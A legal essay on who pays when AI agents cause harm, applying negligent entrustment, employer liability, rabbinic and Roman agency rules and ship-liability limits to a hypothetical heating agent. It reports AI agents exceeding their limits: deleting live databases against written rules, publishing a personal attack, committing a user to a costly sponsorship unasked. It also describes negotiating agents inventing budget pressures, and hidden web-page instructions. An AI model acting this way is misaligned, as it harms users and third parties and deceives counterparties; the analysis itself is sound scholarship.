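A lender can be liable even when he is nowhere near the accident. Engstrom and colleagues describe *Rios v. Smith* (2001), in which a New York man let his son use two all-terrain vehicles. The son lent one to a sixteen-year-old friend, who crashed it and severely injured a passenger. The father was not on the property that day and did not know who would be riding. He was still liable, because he could have foreseen that a boy with two vehicles would ride one and lend the other.

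In *Casebolt*, William Cowan, who ran a construction company, lent a company car to an employee, Lindel Casebolt, to travel to and from a building site in the mountains. When the work ended around noon the next day, the men drank some beer and went to lunch. Cowan left the restaurant while Casebolt was going to the bar for another beer. At about 6:30 that evening, Casebolt drove drunk into oncoming traffic and suffered fatal injuries.

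The court held that a lender's negligence depends on what he knew and did when he handed the thing over, so it does not matter whether he could control it at the time of the accident. That did not help Casebolt's family, who accepted that the original loan was reasonable. But the court also held that a lender who later learns that the user is dangerous must take reasonable steps to end the loan, if he still has the right and the ability to do so. According to a co-worker, Cowan had called Casebolt a "wild man" after a few beers and told other employees not to take him drinking. Cowan denied it, so the court sent the case back for trial. Three justices dissented, and the Chief Justice wrote that responsibility lies with the person who drinks and drives.

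A principal who leaves an AI agent running could breach either duty. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post arguably breached the second, since he let the agent continue after he heard about the post. A principal in a coma cannot breach the second, because she can no longer end the loan.

### What the lender has to find out

The two *Restatement* sections differ in how they treat a lender who avoids learning the facts. Viorst (2018) explains in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities* that the phrase "should know" in section 308 requires a lender to use reasonable diligence to find out the facts, while "reason to know" in section 390 does not require him to investigate. Colorado courts have generally applied section 390.

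In a Vermont case, a dealer sold a snowmobile to a woman it knew was an alcoholic who had recently started drinking again. She was not drunk when she bought it, and nobody had mentioned plans to drink. The court thought the dealer's knowledge fell far short of the usual examples of negligent entrustment, such as lending a car for a dance to a friend who habitually gets drunk at dances.

Crane's position would also depend on which phrase a court used. If he did not know how far the agent's access extended, he may have had no reason to know that it could delete the live data. But a firm that holds its customers' bookings should arguably have checked. Krook expects negligence claims against users to become more useful as the risks of AI agents become common knowledge. A business that gave an agent broad access in 2024 could plausibly say that it had never heard of agents deleting databases,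 but far fewer businesses could say so after the incidents of 2026.

### Suppliers who have let go of the thing

Luella Wilson, an elderly widow in Vermont, lent her grandnephew $6,300 to buy a car. A few weeks later he drove it off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana, seriously injuring a passenger, Mark Vince. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*, the courts found her liable for $950,000.

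In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), the Vermont Supreme Court held that a jury could find a woman liable for giving her grandnephew the money to buy a car, although she had never owned or controlled it. She knew that he had no licence, had failed the driving test several times, and abused alcohol and other drugs. She had told the salesman about the licence and the tests, so the court held that the jury should have considered the claims against him and the dealership too. The court treated a defendant's relationship to the car as only one factor. The most important factor was whether the defendant knew or should have known that entrusting the car to the driver was foolish.

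Other states require control over the thing entrusted. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to hold a father liable for co-signing his adult son's car loan, because nobody can entrust a thing without an "exclusive or superior right of control" over it. In the Missouri case, Susan Carlyle's son crashed at 87 miles an hour or more, killing his passenger. The court assumed that she had paid for the car but still ruled in her favour, because she was neither its buyer nor its seller and could not control its use. A Missouri seller can be liable, however. In 2016 the state's highest court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a gun to a mentally ill woman after her mother warned it not to.

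This disagreement matters less for most AI companies than for car dealers. A dealer loses control when the customer drives away, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can cut the customer off at any time. It looks more like a lender than a seller, so even the Illinois test might cover it. Under *Casebolt*, it would also have to act if it learned that a customer was dangerous. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to Wilson, because it cannot take the model back. A Vermont court might still hold the developer liable for supplying someone it knew to be unfit, but the developer will rarely know who its users are.

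### Lending an agent to an unfit person

The tort fits best when a person misuses an AI agent that somebody else supplied. For example, a company might let a customer keep using a hacking agent after learning that he has attacked a hospital with it. The customer is human, the company knows he is dangerous, and his own wrongdoing causes the harm. Viorst notes that a lender can be liable for a user's foreseeable wrongs, whether deliberate or careless.

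Two of Viorst's examples suggest where courts might draw the line. A federal court held that private sellers could be liable to shooting victims because they knew the buyers were minors and had shown them how to saw off a shotgun barrel. But a petrol station was not liable for selling a cup of petrol to a man who threw it on someone and set it alight, since nobody could have foreseen that. Selling an ordinary chatbot subscription is more like selling the cup of petrol. It would begin to resemble the shotgun case if the company's staff had read the customer's plans and helped him with them.

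### Giving an agent passwords, money and machinery

More often, the principal gives the agent access to something, such as her bank account, her email password or the controls of a boiler. She can naturally be said to have entrusted these things to the agent, but few writers on AI agents have used negligent entrustment by name. They tend to discuss related theories. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) considers negligent hiring, with the example of a manager who employs a known heavy drinker as a delivery driver. *Acting with AI* (2026) mostly works with employers' liability, product liability and professional liability. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects courts to ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing a supplier, testing the agent before use and keeping humans involved.

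There are good reasons for the neglect. Sections 308 and 390 are about lending something to another person, and software is not a person. According to Viorst, the lender is liable only if the user caused the injury negligently or deliberately, and a court cannot find that software was negligent. Vicarious liability faces the same obstacle. A password is also not a chattel, as section 390 requires, although section 308 is wider and covers any "thing" or "activity" under the lender's control, which could include a boiler or the use of a bank account. Section 390 covers only physical harm, so it would not cover money that an agent sends to the wrong person.

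Incompetence is also hard to define for an AI agent. Drivers take tests and can lose their licences, and most people can tell when someone is drunk. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that a duty of care presupposes a professional baseline, and that none exists for AI agents. As a partial answer, Kolt discusses holding agents adapted for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, but he notes that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents.

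Section 307 of the *Restatement* avoids most of these problems. Under that section, it is negligent to use an instrumentality, "whether a human being or a thing", that one knows or should know is too incompetent, inappropriate or defective to use safely. The Ohio Court of Appeals quoted it in 1944 in a case about a plate of waffles that a customer took from a waitress. The instrumentality need not have done anything wrong. Because the rule covers what the principal should know, she cannot avoid liability by refusing to look.

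So software probably cannot be an entrustee in the strict sense, but a victim loses little by bringing an ordinary negligence claim instead. If Engstrom and colleagues are right, the two claims are the same. The older cases are still useful because they focus on whether it was reasonable to give this agent, with its known record, access to this particular thing. An agent that sorts email well may be unfit to hold a company's bank password. A jury could reach the same result in negligence without asking this, but it might not if it thought only about whether AI agents are safe in general.

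Abungu (2026) proposes that courts use clear categories that favour victims to decide whether a defendant owed a duty, and examine the facts in detail only to decide whether he breached it and whether the harm was closely enough connected to his conduct. Giving an unsupervised agent control of machinery could be one such category. The principal would then always owe a duty, but could still show that she had been careful.

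### Was it careless to give the agent the valve?

As with any prior fault, Mara's coma is no defence here, because her liability depends on what she knew about the agent when she gave it control of the valve. If the company that deployed the agent sold it for running heating systems, and it had worked well, she had little reason to think it unfit. The dissent in *Casebolt* cites a Washington case in which an eighteen-year-old college student put his hand into the blade of his neighbours' running lawnmower and sued them for letting him use it. He lost, because people are not expected to question the competence of a student with no obvious impairment who is mowing a lawn. Mara could make the same argument about letting a heating agent control a valve.

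Her position would be weaker if she had connected a general-purpose assistant to the boiler herself, because the tenant could argue that she should have tested it first. A valve that stays open until somebody shuts it is like Maimonides' flame, but an automatic limit on the flow would have made it like his coal.

In the variant, her position is worse with either kind of agent. She saw it open the valve wrongly and had a month to take the control away, as Cowan could have asked for his keys. She also knew something much more specific than the snowmobile dealer knew about its customer. Unless she had reason to think that somebody had fixed the fault, the tenant would again have a good claim.

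The neighbouring firm would first have to find out who gave the agent access to its records. If the deployer connected the two systems, the firm should pursue the deployer for the $40,000, since Mara cannot have entrusted something she never controlled. If the firm opened its own records to her agent to save time on bookings, it gave the access itself and would have trouble blaming anyone else. In either case, it would still be doubtful whether deleted records count as physical harm.

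The shepherd rule suggests that Mara could have protected herself by arranging for a competent friend to take over the agent whenever she was out of reach. The rabbis would then have held the friend liable in her place. Under negligent entrustment, the friend would pay only for his own carelessness, but Mara would still have to choose sensibly. If she had picked a cousin who she knew never answered his phone, the tenant could have added that choice to his claim.

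## The principal answers for the agent's wrongs: employees, permitted drivers and owners riding as passengers

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose them sensibly. This rule is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", and it is the most common form of vicarious liability. A lender who picks a sensible borrower, by contrast, usually owes nothing if the borrower crashes. If Mara had employed a human caretaker who carelessly flooded the flat, she would have been liable however well she had chosen him. Several writers think the same should be true when the caretaker is software.

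### Employees at work and employees on a frolic

Lior quotes the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, under which an employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. An employee is outside it when following an independent course of conduct that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The employer needs only the right to control the work, so a delivery company pays for its drivers' collisions on the job even though it cannot watch them at every junction.

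Conduct outside the scope of employment is traditionally called a frolic, a term from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case about a pedestrian knocked down by a cart. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if his servant had merely gone out of his way while on the master's business, even against implied orders, but not if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own". Courts call the smaller departure a detour.

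Errands often mix the employer's business with the worker's own. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the hypothetical example of a man hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for himself. During the stop he hits somebody's car. The common law has many cases like this, but their outcomes depend heavily on the facts.

The American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) is surprisingly close to Mara's. A Coast Guard sailor came back drunk to his ship, which was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn, and turned the wheels that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports and part of the dock sank. The sailor was plainly not trying to serve the Coast Guard. Judge Friendly still held the government liable, because an enterprise should not be able to disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities,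 and sailors returning drunk are a characteristic risk of operating ships. That test does not depend on the wrongdoer's purposes, which makes it easier to apply to software than the frolic test.

Independent contractors are an important exception. Someone who hires a builder to produce a result, and leaves the methods to him, is generally not liable for the builder's carelessness. The victim can sue the builder instead.

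### "There is no agent for wrongdoing"

Rabbinic law takes the opposite approach to wrongdoing. The Talmud usually treats a person's agent as the person himself, so a man can betroth a wife through a messenger. But tractate Kiddushin says there is no agency for wrongdoing, because when a master and his pupil give conflicting orders, one should obey the master. God has forbidden the act, so the agent should refuse the sender's request and is himself responsible if he carries it out. The Talmud gives the example of a competent messenger who carries a fire and must pay for the damage himself.

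The maxim protects even a sender who ordered the wrong, whereas respondeat superior can make an employer liable for an act he forbade. The maxim's reasoning depends on an agent who could have listened to the master instead of the sender. Two later rabbis used this to limit the maxim when discussing a courtyard, which can acquire things for its owner much as an agent would, including stolen things. Ravina said that the maxim applies only when the agent is himself bound by the prohibition, and Rav Sama said that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard meets neither condition, so the maxim does not protect its owner.

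Software is not bound by any commandment, so on Ravina's view a principal who sends an AI agent to do wrong is responsible for the wrong. To apply Rav Sama's view, someone would have to decide whether an AI agent makes choices. Neither view would probably make Mara liable, because she never asked for a flood. The rule about the coal also weighs against holding the principal responsible, since the sender is not liable in human courts when his messenger is a deaf-mute or a child, whom the rabbis thought incapable of being agents.

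### Lending a car in Florida and elsewhere

Most people who lend a car do not employ the driver, so respondeat superior does not make them liable for the driver's negligence. But in *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court classed the car as a dangerous instrumentality and held that an owner who lets someone else drive it on public roads is liable for that person's negligence, whether or not the driver is on the owner's business. The victim must still prove that the driver was negligent but, unlike in a negligent entrustment claim, need not prove that the owner was careless in choosing the driver.

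A Florida car owner remains liable even when the driver departs from the use the owner allowed. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), the rental contract did not authorize the person driving. The court still held the company liable because an owner who voluntarily hands over a car can escape liability only if something close to theft has happened. Florida's legislature later capped what private owners who lend their cars must pay.

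Some other states reached a similar result by legislation. New York's owner-consent statute makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone driving with his express or implied permission, and a Minnesota statute treats the driver as the owner's agent. California also has an owner-consent statute, but it sets low caps on damages.

In the Graves Amendment of 2005, Congress then exempted companies that rent or lease vehicles from liability based only on ownership, provided that they were not themselves negligent. In *Vargas v. Enterprise Leasing Co.* (2011), the Florida Supreme Court held that the amendment overrode the state's rule for companies that lease cars. A Floridian who lends her car to a neighbour may therefore have to pay for his crash, even though a rental company that was not negligent would owe nothing for an identical one.

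A legislature could treat AI agents as dangerous instrumentalities, making anyone who uses one liable for its mistakes. The companies that supply agents by subscription would presumably ask for an exemption like the one Congress gave car rental firms. If they got it, liability would fall on the landlords and small businesses that use the agents, who are less able to spread the loss or make the agents safer.

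### The owner in the passenger seat

For a long time, courts were stricter with an owner who was in the car than with one who had stayed at home. In *Gochee v. Wagner* (1931), New York's highest court held that the driver's carelessness counted against an owner riding as a passenger, because an owner who is present keeps the right to control the driving. If another careless motorist injured him, he recovered nothing, even if he had been helpless to prevent the accident. New York did not apply the same bar to an owner who was elsewhere and sued for damage to the car.

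In *Weber v. Stokely-Van Camp* (1966), an employer was hurt while riding in his own vehicle with an employee driving. The employee and the other driver had both been careless. Under the old rule, the employee's fault would have counted as the employer's, which would have barred his claim under Minnesota law at the time. The Minnesota Supreme Court abandoned the rule for car accidents, reasoning that a passenger cannot really control a driver in modern traffic and would probably make things worse by trying. Pennsylvania's highest court relied on similar reasoning in *Smalich v. Westfall* (1970), where a car's owner had died in a collision while someone else was driving. New York abandoned its rule in *Kalechman v. Drew Auto Rental* (1973).

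The courts in these cases called the passenger's control a fiction only to stop it from defeating the passenger's own claim. Weber's employer would still have had to pay a pedestrian his employee ran over, because the purpose of vicarious liability is to find somebody who can pay, which has little to do with actual control. The change is not universal. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement* on dividing up fault would still charge a plaintiff with another person's negligence whenever he would have been liable for it as a defendant. Under comparative negligence, though, that now usually reduces his damages instead of eliminating them.

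PocketOS is in the position of the owner in the passenger seat, since its own agent helped cause its loss. If it sued Railway for keeping the backups in the same volume as the live data, Railway could argue that the agent's mistake was PocketOS's mistake. Under the reasoning in *Weber*, only PocketOS's own carelessness should count against it, such as leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Under the *Restatement*'s rule, the agent's mistake might count against it too, if a court treated the agent like an employee.

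The cases also bear on firms that have a person review an AI agent's work and approve each step. If the agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, the reviewer has about as much control over it as Weber had over the steering wheel. It would be unfair to call the reviewer negligent for failing to stop one bad step, but that should not excuse the firm.

### When the principal is insane, unconscious or dead

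A legal agent, a person with authority to act for another, can lose that authority without being told. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband let his wife order goods on his credit and then became insane. She kept ordering boots and shoes from Drew, and the husband refused to pay after he recovered. The English Court of Appeal held him liable because he had presented his wife to Drew as his agent and Drew had no notice of the illness.

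In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the agents bore the loss. Solicitors went on defending a lawsuit for a client who, unknown to them, had been certified insane. The court ordered them to pay the other side's wasted costs themselves because they had implicitly promised that they had a client's authority. They were liable even though they didn't know the promise was false.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is more favorable to agents. Under section 3.07, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it or, as against a third party, once that party has notice. Section 3.08 applies a similar rule to incapacity, but the agent must have notice that the incapacity is permanent or that a court has declared the principal incapable. A principal can also sign a document, such as a durable power of attorney, under which the authority survives her incapacity.

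A human caretaker would therefore keep his authority through Mara's nine days in hospital, even if he visited her there, because her coma isn't permanent and nobody has told him it is. If Mara died, he would lose his authority when he learned of her death.

Software does not fit this scheme well, because there is nobody to notify. An agent with access to Mara's inbox might process an email about her death and go on taking bookings. If notice had to reach the agent, its authority might never end. If authority ended at death, as the older common law held, people who dealt with the agent in good faith would lose out and could not recover from it the way Yonge's opponent recovered from the solicitors. The best rule is probably that notice to the company running the agent is enough, since that company can shut the account down.

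Lior considers the problem smaller, arguing that a principal's death, insolvency or mental incapacity ends only one agency relationship and the AI system passes to another principal. That is true if an heir or guardian takes over, but Lior's argument does not cover the days before then, when no one has yet taken over and Mara's agent does its damage.

These rules mostly determine who must honour contracts and pay for goods, and they give less guidance on floods. But they show that the law has never treated a principal's unconsciousness as automatically ending her responsibility for what her agent does.

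### Treating software as an employee

The simplest argument for extending the rule to AI agents is that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using one in place of a human agent, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They model their approach on the liability of principals, but because AI programs have no intentions, they argue that courts should judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who use them to those standards. Where the law applies strict liability or the highest duty of care to a human in the same role, it should do the same for the AI program. They would also hold people liable for carelessly training or supervising an AI program and for hosting one that creates foreseeable risks.

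Lior goes further and would hold the human principal liable without fault. An AI system can never pay damages, so the threat of liability can influence only the principal. Liability without fault gives the principal a reason to use the agent less as well as more carefully, whereas negligence law mainly affects how carefully she uses it. Lior admits that identifying the principal is the hardest part, and would look for whoever has the greatest ability to monitor, supervise and guide the system. If a security robot runs over a toddler in a shopping centre's car park, the principal is probably the centre that sent it on patrol. But if the robot's designer knew of the fault and failed to update the software, the centre and the designer should share the liability.

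Lior's rule goes further than the law on human employees. An employer owes nothing if his driver hits someone without being careless. Under Lior's rule, the user of an AI agent would pay even if a careful human would have done the same thing. This is strict liability, although it is described in the terms of employment law. Ayres and Balkin's version keeps the comparison with a human employee, so the user has the same protection as an employer.

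Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar conclusion by looking at intent in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX). Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and hold people to the words of their contracts rather than their private thoughts. So courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without making the system a legal person. More autonomy should put more risk on the principal, because someone who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how it will be used. A broad system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) would then work like a broad job description, and everything the agent did in pursuit of it would fall within the scope of employment.

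They support this with experiments. In one, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, one as buyer and one as seller. The agents always reached a deal, but they invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. In human agency law, a principal generally answers for lies an agent tells within the scope of its authority. Gervais and Nay think the results suggest that such lies are a predictable by-product of letting an agent bargain. Because these were simulations, they do not show how often agents lie in real negotiations, but they do make it harder for a firm to say that it could never have imagined such lies.

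They also compare AI agents with animals. People designed the agent's objectives, so its conduct can be traced to their choices in a way that an ox's cannot. The comparison supports liability for developers and deployers, but less strongly for a user like Mara, who chose a product and gave it a job but designed very little.

### Can software go on a frolic?

Lior thinks the test for scope of employment is unnecessary for AI systems. Unlike a human employee, an AI system has no private life and is an agent from the moment someone switches it on. Its typical fault is "excessive loyalty", such as taking extreme measures to finish a task.

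*Acting with AI* (June 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It classes an agent's changing its goals without checking with its user as a "computational frolic". Under its approach, the user's liability then ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. Even when the agent keeps its goal but chooses a harmful way of reaching it, the paper argues that the user is more like someone who hires an independent contractor, and that liability should fall on whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without limits.

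In early 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said that he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under the framework this was not a frolic, because a sponsorship is a means of getting into Davos. But Heyneman had not approved it, and much of the blame would therefore go to whoever let the agent commit him to such a sum without asking.

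*Acting with AI* proposes that courts separate the two categories by reading the agent's log. They would look for a goal set by a human, steps connecting that goal to the harmful act, permission for the act, and the user's confirmation if the act was risky. The log is a much better record than most employers have of what an employee was doing at the time of an accident. Still, an agent's recorded reasons may not be its real ones, and a defendant may control the log. The paper proposes that courts draw inferences against a party whose logs are missing or selective.

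Lior's argument dates from 2020, when most systems did one job, and it seems too confident now. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had a loosely defined mission to fix bugs and blog about the work, and a personal attack served that mission poorly. But the frolic doctrine fits AI agents badly. An employer escapes liability for a frolic because the employee was acting for himself and can be held liable. When an AI agent drifts from its task, no other person is acting for himself. If the user's liability ends, the victim depends on a developer who may be abroad, insolvent or, for a free model, hard to identify.

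Judge Friendly's test in *Bushey* offers a middle course between the two. A court could ask whether the harm is characteristic of the activity for which the principal was using the agent. Deleting the wrong files is a characteristic accident of coding agents, as committing someone to an unwanted contract is of agents that negotiate. The agent's departure from its instructions would not excuse the principal in either case. If an agent that controls the heating started a libel campaign against a stranger, the user would have a strong argument that the victim should seek compensation from the developer instead.

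### "The AI did it" is no longer a defence in California

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system has been unable to argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* prints the provision, which lawyers call by its bill number, AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), mentions chatbots that had coaxed children toward self-harm.

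AB 316 is narrower than it appears, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, stress that it does not create strict liability. It therefore falls well short of respondeat superior, which makes an employer liable even if it was careful. A user of an AI agent in California can still avoid liability by showing that she took reasonable care, as long as her defense does not rely on the agent's independence. Lee and colleagues also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

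Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, made a similar point on 25 September 2026, when he objected to language that makes AI tools sound like people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports the remarks in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, along with the Commission's formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

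Unlike Lior, who treats the agent as a servant, Ferguson treats it as a tool. Its user is then liable for his own act, like a person swinging a hammer, and no vicarious liability is needed. That works well when the agent follows instructions. Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had done as it was told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, though it never exceeded the access it had been given. Brinsa also cautions that Ferguson's remarks are an enforcement instinct with no rule or court decision behind them.

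### The missing wrongdoer

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, so lawyers who defend AI companies can argue that it doesn't apply when there is no wrongdoer. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an AI system's autonomy can then shield everyone behind it from liability. Suppose a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user's request was innocent, and the agents' independence makes it hard to show that the user supervised them.

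Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the warning came as the Trump administration was promoting lawsuits as an alternative to new rules. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is difficult to prove when an agent breaks in on its own initiative.

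The fact that nobody can sue an AI agent should not protect its principal, which answers part of the objection. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer injured his own wife. A wife in New York could not then sue her husband, and the employer argued that it could not be liable if he was not. Judge Cardozo rejected this because the immunity was personal to the husband and his driving was still wrongful.

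But the husband could drive carelessly, and it is less clear that software can. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard partly answers this. Negligence law already compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever his state of mind. A court could make the same comparison for an agent's conduct without deciding whether anyone was to blame. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose using an AI system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the fault of the people who shaped it.

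Lior avoids the objection by conceding that the principal is, strictly speaking, primarily liable, because the agent has no liability to pass on. But the label has consequences. An employer can in principle recover from the careless employee what he paid, while a principal can't recover anything from software. Some insurance policies cover vicarious liability but exclude primary liability for an agent's acts. A landlord with such a policy could be uninsured if a court classified her liability as primary.

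None of these answers shows that current law already makes users liable in this way. To extend respondeat superior to AI agents, a judge would have to treat software as an employee even though the law doesn't treat it as a person for any purpose. Legislation would be cleaner, and some is under discussion. Stanciuc describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Both focus on developers, so neither would make Mara liable as an employer.

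### Mara as an employer

The different versions send the bills to different people.

| Approach | The flood ($30,000) | The deleted records ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Mara pays if a careful caretaker would not have opened the valve | Mara pays if a careful employee would not have deleted them |
| Lior | The principal pays, whether or not a careful human would have done the same | The same |
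| *Acting with AI* | Mostly the deployer or developer, unless Mara approved the risky step | The developer, if no logged step connects the deletion to Mara's task |
| AB 316 | No automatic liability; Mara cannot plead the agent's autonomy | The same |

Ayres and Balkin's approach is the easiest to defend for the flood. A human caretaker would have kept his authority during Mara's short coma, and she would have had to pay for his careless mistake. It would be strange if she saved $30,000 by using an AI subscription instead. Her knowledge of an earlier error matters much less here than under the warning rules, because an employer is liable for an employee's first mistake as well as his second.

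Lior's approach looks harsher, but if the principal is whoever can best monitor and guide the agent, it is hard to see how that could be Mara on day three. The deployer could still see the agent and switch it off, so a court might name the deployer as a principal alongside her or instead of her. That depends on whether the ability to control the agent is measured when she set it up or when the valve opened. Under ordinary respondeat superior, an employer's momentary inability to control the employee is irrelevant, which suggests that Mara should remain at least one of the principals.

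The firm has a stronger claim under an employment model than in negligence. A human caretaker who knowingly wiped a neighbour's booking records might have committed conversion, the tort of seriously interfering with someone else's property. Some courts, including New York's highest, accept that electronic records can be converted, and the usual reluctance to compensate purely financial loss does not apply to conversion. The firm would have to persuade a court to presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, as Ayres and Balkin propose. It would also have to show that the deletion was connected to the job. If the agent was trying to clear up a double booking that involved both businesses, the connection is clear. If it entered the firm's system for no discernible reason, Mara has her best argument for calling the deletion a frolic. If that argument succeeded, the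 firm would have to seek its $40,000 from the deployer or the developer.

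## Liability limited to what did the harm: surrendered animals, ships and AI agents with their own funds

An employer who is liable for a worker's mistake normally has to pay for all the harm, however large. Several older rules made an absent principal liable for harm he could not have prevented, but limited his loss to the thing that did the harm. The rabbis' half damages, for example, came only out of the ox's body. Roman law, English law and the law of the sea all had rules like this, and some scholars now want one for AI agents.

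### Pay, or hand over the animal

Under the Twelve Tables, a Roman code from about 450 BC, the owner of an animal that had done damage could either pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. The ninth book of Justinian's *Digest* opens with the rules for the victim's claim, called the *actio de pauperie*. The jurist Ulpian defined *pauperies* as damage done without a wrong, because an animal has no reason and so cannot commit one. *Law-Following AI* likewise treats animals as able to act but unable to break the law.

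The owner's liability depended on whether the animal had acted against its nature, like a horse that kicks out of viciousness, and not on where the owner was or what he knew. If the horse kicked because somebody had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person instead. With an AI agent, the equivalent of that person might be a stranger who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

The victim sued whoever owned the animal when he brought his claim, even if someone else had owned it on the day of the accident. If the animal died before the case formally began, the victim lost his claim.

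Roman law offered masters the same choice when a slave committed a wrong, and handing over the slave is called noxal surrender. Gaius thought it unjust for a master to lose more than the slave's own body because of the slave's wrongdoing. The rule was far more unjust to the slave, a human being whom his master could use to settle a debt. A master had to pay in full if he knew of the wrong and failed to stop it when he could have, so the limit on liability protected a master who was away.

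Handing over an AI agent would do little to compensate the person it harmed. A Roman who was given an ox could put it to work or sell it, but Mara's tenant could get a similar agent for the price of a subscription, so the agent would need to come with some money.

Roman law also had a model for agents with their own funds. Masters often let slaves run businesses with a fund called a *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the master. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the master, but only for as much as the fund contained, after deducting what the slave owed the master, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. A master who had authorised the deal owed the whole price. Mukherjee and Chang see AI as the latest version of this paradox, in which something without legal personhood can do business. But the *peculium* rule applied to contracts, while a master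 whose slave committed a wrong could surrender the slave instead of paying damages. Using an AI agent's account to pay for flood damage would therefore combine the two rules.

England had a harsher rule for deaths. A thing that killed someone was a *deodand* and was forfeit to the Crown, in theory for pious uses. In practice an inquest jury put a value on it and the owner paid. The victim's family had no right to the money. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, noticed that juries often spared owners by blaming only a minor part of the thing. Juries were less lenient with railways, and in 1841 one set a deodand of £1,000 on a train that had crashed near Reading. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, the same year it gave bereaved families a general right to sue.

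### Ships beyond their owners' reach

An eighteenth-century shipowner in Bristol could not supervise a captain off Jamaica, because a letter might take two months to arrive. In 1734, after a captain had made off with a cargo of gold, Parliament limited what owners owed for such thefts, if they had not known of them, to the value of the ship and its freight (the money earned by carrying the cargo). Congress passed a broader law in 1851, mainly to encourage people to invest in shipping. It also covers collisions and most other losses that occur without the owner's "privity or knowledge". The Dutch jurist Grotius had argued in 1625 that nobody would want to own ships if he feared unlimited liability for what captains did.

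A claimant could also sue the ship itself, in an action *in rem*. The court seized the ship and, if necessary, sold it. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a ship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had required it to take on board. Such cases let a court decide the rights of owners who are absent or unknown, and Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) stress in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that they do not make ships into persons. Courts have used the same procedure against casks of wine and a powder sold as a cure for drunkenness.

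The American limit can be very hard on victims because courts measure the ship's value after the accident. All that was left of the *Titanic* was its recovered lifeboats, worth about $4,500. Its owners added the fares and freight for the voyage and sought to limit their liability to about $92,000, against claims of about $16 million. They settled for $664,000. When the dive boat *Conception* burned and sank off California in 2019, killing 34 people, its owners valued it at nothing. Congress then excluded small passenger boats from the law.

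A shipowner loses the limit, and pays for all the harm, if he knew or should have found out before the ship sailed that something was wrong with it. This is close to the rule of prior fault, except that a careful owner still pays up to the value of the ship. The limit remains even though its original reason no longer applies, since an owner can now telephone his captain at any hour.

### Holmes and the guilty thing

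Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, tried to explain all these rules in the first lecture of *The Common Law* (1881). He thought they began as vengeance on whatever had done the harm, out of the same impulse that makes a civilised man "kick a door when it pinches his finger". In his account, the victim was at first entitled to the animal or slave, though owners could pay to keep them. Over time, payment became the main duty. People forgot the original reason for the rule but kept it and found new justifications.

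Ships were Holmes's best evidence. He imagined a leased ship, commanded by the lessee's captain, that was at fault in a collision with another ship. The owner had no control over the captain and owed nothing personally, yet a court could sell his ship to pay for the damage. Holmes thought this made sense only if people had once regarded the ship as the wrongdoer.

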